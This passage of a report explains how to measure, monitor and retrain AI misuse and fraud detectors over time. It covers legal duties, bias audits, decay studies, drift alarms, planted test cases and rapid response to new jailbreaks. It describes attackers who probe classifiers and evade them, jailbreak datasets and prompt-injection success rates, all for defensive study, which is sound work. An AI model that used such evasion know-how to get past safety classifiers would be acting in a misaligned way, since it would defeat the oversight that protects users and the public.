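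The EU's AI Act treats fraud detection unevenly. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits, which will bring duties on data quality and human oversight, among others. The list also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but explicitly excludes those that detect financial fraud. A model like Rotterdam's could therefore count as high-risk while a bank's fraud model doesn't. Screening chatbot users for misuse is not on the list.

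Discrimination law can apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Holstege and colleagues explain that under EU law, a neutral rule that disadvantages one ethnic group is indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A company that had never compared its error rates across groups would struggle to show that its rule was necessary.

### Checking without demographic data

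Companies often don't know their users' ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts collecting it. The AI Act allows some use of such data to find and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues say it is still unclear how the two laws fit together. They tested a method that doesn't need ethnicity data. It starts with all the students in one group and repeatedly splits whichever group has the most uneven treatment, using details such as age and type of education. It then checks on separate data whether the group that differs most really gets more high-risk scores or only appeared to by chance.

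When applied to the Dutch student grants, the method found that the group with the most high-risk scores contained many vocational students who lived near their parents. National statistics confirmed that these traits matched those of students with a non-European migration background. The method finds groups that a system flags more often, but people still have to investigate whether the flags are wrong.

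An AI company already knows each conversation's language, each account's age and usually the user's country. It could have reviewers re-examine a random sample of flags in each language. The reviewers need to know the language well, or they may repeat the classifier's mistakes. If they found that 30% of flags were wrong in one language and 40% in another, the difference would probably be real with 300 flags from each, but could easily be chance with 50. Nearly all users are honest, so the company can then estimate each group's false positive rate by dividing the number of honest users it flagged by the number of users in the group. If it flagged 2,000 of a million Portuguese speakers and 90% of the flags were wrong, the rate would be about 0.18%.

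## Testing for decay and keeping the detector current

A detector's error rates change after a company measures them, because attackers, honest users and the company's own rules change. The company therefore has to keep testing and updating the detector, without flagging more honest people with each update. Malware researchers have worked out much of this routine.

### Testing on later data

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle all the labelled examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. The detector therefore trains on some examples that are newer than the ones it is tested on. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this inflates the scores of detectors for malicious Android apps. It tested two published detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. With the three years mixed together, the detectors' F1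 scores were 0.91 and 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Malicious apps come in families, so a shuffled training set probably contains relatives of most of the malicious apps in the test set.

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a realistic test. Every training example must be older than every test example. Malicious and honest examples must come from the same months, because otherwise the detector may learn to tell dates apart, as one of Martins da Cruz and Cormack's spam filters did. The test must also contain a realistic share of malicious cases. Breaking this last rule can hide decay completely. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malicious, the weaker detector scored 0.96 on the later years instead of 0.32, but a detector that flagged every app would have scored about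 0.95.

An AI company can't easily follow the third rule. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, a realistic test set with 300 malicious users would need three million users. The company can instead measure recall and the false positive rate separately, then calculate precision for a plausible base rate.

The test should also train the detector only on labels available at the time, since a detector trained in January could not have used a label that arrived in May. It should include ambiguous cases too. Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that only a few antivirus programs had flagged, about 13% of the collection they drew on. The equivalent in AI is dual-use work, where a classifier is most likely to be wrong.

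To compare detectors over time, the researchers used the area under the curve of monthly scores, which they call AUT. For scores *f*₁ to *f*ₙ over *n* months,

AUT = [(*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2 + (*f*₂ + *f*₃)/2 + … + (*f*ₙ₋₁ + *f*ₙ)/2] / (*n* − 1)

Here are two invented detectors:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Detector B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

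B is better over four months, but a company that retrains every two months should choose A. Likewise, in the real test, a deep-learning detector had the highest AUT over 24 months, at 0.64, but one of the older designs beat it for the first few months. AUT can be calculated from any performance measure. For a misuse classifier, recall at a fixed false positive rate would be better than F1, because F1 depends on the base rate.

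The closest thing to such a test for AI misuse is *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which combined 3,900 jailbreak prompts with 19,650 harmless ones, all dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

This shows that a fixed misuse detector can decay, but it's weak evidence of how fast one would decay today. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts were built from just 76 templates on a website where people shared and rated jailbreaks, and the researchers used the votes to simulate each jailbreak's daily popularity. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it. A detector that people are trying to evade could decay much faster.

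### Alarms that don't need labels

Labels can take weeks to arrive, so a company can also watch the number of flags, the spread of scores and the topics of requests. A drift alarm goes off when recent data differs from earlier data by more than chance would explain. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), Sethi and Kantardzic point out that such alarms also react to changes that don't affect the detector's accuracy, and reviewers must spend time checking these false alarms. One of their earlier methods watches only cases near the threshold, where a change is most likely to matter, and raised fewer false alarms than a method that watched all the data.

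The choice of time window also matters. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, looked for leaks in a water network by monitoring changes in pressure. With day-long windows, their alarm went off at weekends, when people use water differently, but with week-long windows it mainly picked up the leak. They also proved that the common ways of choosing windows all miss some real changes, because those changes average out over the windows. Combining alarms that use different windows means fewer changes are missed.

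A careful adversary is harder to notice than a leak. Sethi and Kantardzic describe attackers who first probe the detector and then change only the malicious cases to look normal. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and flags 1% of them. Chance alone makes the daily number of flags vary by about 100. If 80 attackers learn to stay below the threshold, the service gets 80 fewer flags, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary daily variation.

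One partial solution is to run several models and track how often they disagree, since one model may still flag someone who has learned to get past another. Sethi and Kantardzic designed a system of several models to handle attackers. It detected simulated attacks that ordinary alarms missed, and needed labels for less than 6% of the data on average.

### Planted cases

A company can also test its live system by sending it requests known to be harmful or harmless. Suppose it plants 300 harmful requests a week and the system normally catches 95% of them, or 285. That count would typically vary by about four by chance. If the system started catching only 90%, the count would fall to about 270, and the company would notice within a week. With only 50 planted requests a week, the same decline would lower the expected count from 47.5 to 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

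The company needs one set of cases that never changes and another that it keeps building from recent attacks. If recall falls on the fixed set, something in the system has probably broken, while a fall only on the new set probably means attackers have found new methods. Both sets have to stay out of the training data, or the detector can memorise them. Planting harmless cases is useful too. If Discord had uploaded a few pictures of chessboards from test accounts, the disappearance of those accounts would have immediately revealed the bug that was banning people.

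### Measuring an attacker's effort

Planted cases can't include methods unknown to the company, so it also has to pay people to look for them. These testers should be able to see what gets through and adapt, as real attackers do. Kath and colleagues describe using language models to attack a system continuously and find its weaknesses, which would allow much more frequent tests.

Automated attackers don't behave quite like people, though. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) used data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. The people were much less successful than the researchers' automated attacks, which suggests that automated tests can overstate the danger. The gap may be smaller today because attackers can also use AI tools.

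How much effort testers needed to break a system is much more informative than whether they eventually broke it. Gabani cites a large public competition on prompt injection in which all 13 leading models failed at least some of the time, so they would all have received the same result on a pass-or-fail test. But the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for the strongest model (about one in 200) to 8.5% for the weakest (about one in 12).

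Effort is also worth reporting when testers find nothing. If they spend 1,000 hours without finding a hole, and holes turn up at a steady average rate, the company can be 95% confident that finding one takes more than about 330 hours on average. This result applies only to attackers with similar skills, tools and knowledge of the system to the testers.

### Tracking what attackers pay

The company can turn effort into money with a rough formula:

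cost per success = (attempts per success / attempts per account before a ban) × price of an account

If an attacker needs 200 attempts to succeed, loses each account after 20 attempts and pays $5 per account, a success costs $50 plus the attacker's time. If account sellers halve their price, the $50 falls to $25, even though the classifier is as good as before. The company could restore the original cost by banning accounts after ten attempts.

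As Thomas and colleagues found with Google, account prices can show whether a defence is working, and they don't depend on the company's own labels. A company that buys a few accounts every month can also see how long they survive. A falling price may mean that the defence is weakening, but it may also mean that attackers have lost interest or moved to an open-weight model, so the company should check the price against its other tests.

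### Retraining on a schedule

When these tests show decay, the simplest response is to retrain regularly. To test how many new labels this takes, Pendlebury and colleagues retrained a detector each month after labelling the apps it was least sure about.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over two years | AUT, first detector | AUT, second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
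| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling 5% of the apps gave more than four-fifths of the improvement from labelling everything. The researchers cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand, so 5% would take about two days a month. But an attacker who has evaded the detector may get a confidently low score, and reviewers who look only at uncertain cases would miss the attack. Some labels should therefore come from random audits. Retraining didn't fully solve the problem either. A longer version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that performance may still be inconsistent over time.

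Piet and colleagues retrained their detector on its own labels for each week's prompts, instead of new human labels. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, the same as a detector retrained on human labels. A detector that was never updated caught 95.8%.

This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly and the detector began with a month of human labels. When it began with only a week of labels and retrained every two months, it did no better than a detector that never changed. In a test on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak it had never seen, it caught only 10% and 14% of the successful ones. A detector can't learn about an attack from its own labels if it labels that attack harmless.

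Piet and colleagues therefore built a second monitor, which checks whether suspicious wording also gets a model to answer other forbidden questions. It caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. It had a false positive rate of 1%, so the researchers suggest using it to alert analysts instead of retraining the detector automatically.

### Responding to a new attack

A company that has just discovered an attack may not want to wait for the next scheduled update. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a detector could learn from a single example. They took six jailbreak methods, had a language model generate as many as 1,000 variations on one example of each, and retrained a classifier on the results. Attacks of the same kind then succeeded 99.6% less often, and modified versions succeeded 93.6% less often. Without the variations, about 12% of all attacks still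 got through, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

The researchers also had a model write text-matching rules. These worked well against the original attacks but much less well against modified ones. SpamAssassin's handwritten rules had the same weakness. All five methods the researchers tried increased refusals of harmless requests, though the retrained classifier increased them least.

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 had a similar result. It blocked Amazon's technique but also flagged more harmless coding. The repair took over two weeks, so "rapid" may overstate the speed once a company has to test and release the change. Peng and colleagues also say this approach suits misuse where each failure does limited damage, because somebody has to succeed before the company can respond. It is not enough for weapons if a single answer could cause serious harm.

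Rewriting the policy that a general model reads is probably the fastest option, since it needs no retraining. Kath and colleagues describe a related system, LLM-Sentry, in which reviewers add new attacks to a collection of examples that the detector consults. But a general model can be less accurate than a specialised one. Gabani cites a study of 150,000 Reddit comments in which small models trained for moderation had 25.7% higher recall on average than large general models given no examples. A company could change the policy text first and train a specialised classifier in the meantime.

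A new policy also makes some old labels wrong. Anthropic's decision to allow more biology questions changed the correct label for many requests, whereas Piet and colleagues assumed that a prompt's correct label never changes. The company has to relabel its test cases after a change like this, or an improvement may look like decay.

### How repeated retraining can go wrong

Li and colleagues studied what happens when a company repeats the cycle many times. Their method trains a classifier, has a simulated attacker modify each malicious example to get past it, adds the successful versions to the training data, and trains again. It stops when the attacker can't produce anything new, which took between five and 20 rounds in their experiments. At that point,

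error against the simulated attacker ≤ error on the final training data

This holds because the training data already include the attacker's best response to the final classifier. The method keeps every earlier attack, so it should avoid the problem in Dalvi's spam game, where the filter stopped catching old tricks and the spammer went back to them. But the guarantee covers only the simulated attacker, and a real attacker may find a better attack.

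Every round adds malicious examples and no honest ones, which could make the classifier too suspicious. Li and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on ordinary data. But when Pendlebury and colleagues raised the malicious share of one detector's training data from 10% to 50%, the number of malicious apps it missed fell from 3,851 to 1,793, while its false positives rose from 965 to 3,728. Li and colleagues warn that correcting for this by removing some of the added attacks, or giving them less weight, cancels their guarantee.

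If each repair makes the detector wrongly flag another 0.02% of harmless requests, ten repairs add 0.2%, or four times the total refusal rate Anthropic reported for its 2026 classifier. Before each release, the company can test the new version on recent harmless traffic and adjust the threshold to keep the false positive rate where it was. It can then run the old planted cases to check whether the new version misses attacks the detector used to catch.

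Sometimes retraining can't help. Sethi and Kantardzic discuss attackers who imitate honest users so well that the detector's signals no longer separate the two groups. The company then has to use different signals, such as the account's history, or restrict the capability for everyone.

### What published evaluations leave out

Gabani's review covers 49 studies and surveys, collected up to May 2026, relevant to using language models in fraud detection and content moderation. Of the 18 on fraud and investigation, none reports how long each decision takes, what it costs or whether the model's probabilities are calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the cases it rates as 30% likely to be fraud are fraud. Without calibration, a company can't safely use the model's scores in the cost rule for deciding when to act. Only one of the 18 deals directly with drift.

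*FAA Framework* tested its automated investigator on 500 cases and reported the number of steps and the amount of text processed. Even this detailed evaluation didn't report speed, monetary cost, calibration or performance under attack.

Moderation research does somewhat better. In one live trial that Gabani cites, a new classifier reduced views of unwanted livestreams by 6–8%, which is a better measure of its practical value than an accuracy score. Gabani did the review alone and searched more specifically for this kind of evidence in moderation than in fraud, so the review may exaggerate the contrast. A brief check in July 2026 also found new papers that report calibration and response times, but the review's totals don't include them.

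Gabani proposes a long-term study that would track thresholds, reviewers' corrections and test attacks, and link each alarm to a specific action. For example, a company could decide in advance to retrain the detector if recall on new planted cases falls by five points.

### Figures to ask a company for

The table lists what an outsider would need to judge a misuse classifier, and what Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have published.

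| Figure | What is public |
|---|---|
| Recall each month on attacks newer than the training data, at a fixed false positive rate | Recall on test sets for particular releases, but no monthly series |
| False positive rate on real traffic | Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate from a silent trial, which also counts correct refusals |
| Precision, from a random sample of flags | Nothing |
| Misuse found in a random sample of unflagged traffic | Nothing |
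| Effort per successful attack, and what the testers knew | Anthropic's hours and attempts for some versions |
| Time from the first misuse to discovery, and from discovery to repair | Dates for a few cases, such as Fable 5 |
| Share of bans that are mistaken, from a random sample | Anthropic's totals for appeals and reversals, which can't show this |
| Error rates by language and country | Nothing |
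| Price and survival time of purchased accounts | Nothing from the companies, though Qian reports resale prices for access to Claude |

The first figure is the most important for judging decay. A company could publish it without revealing its signals or its threshold. The company should also give the number of test cases and the date of each update. Without the update dates, a steady line could mean either that one classifier kept working or that the company kept replacing it.

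Outsiders can collect some of this evidence. Gabani cites AI Watchman, a 2025 project that tracked how models handled more than 400 social issues and detected unannounced policy changes. Researchers could send the same harmless but borderline requests every month and count the refusals. They would need the company's permission to measure recall this way, because that requires sending harmful requests, which could get their accounts banned.
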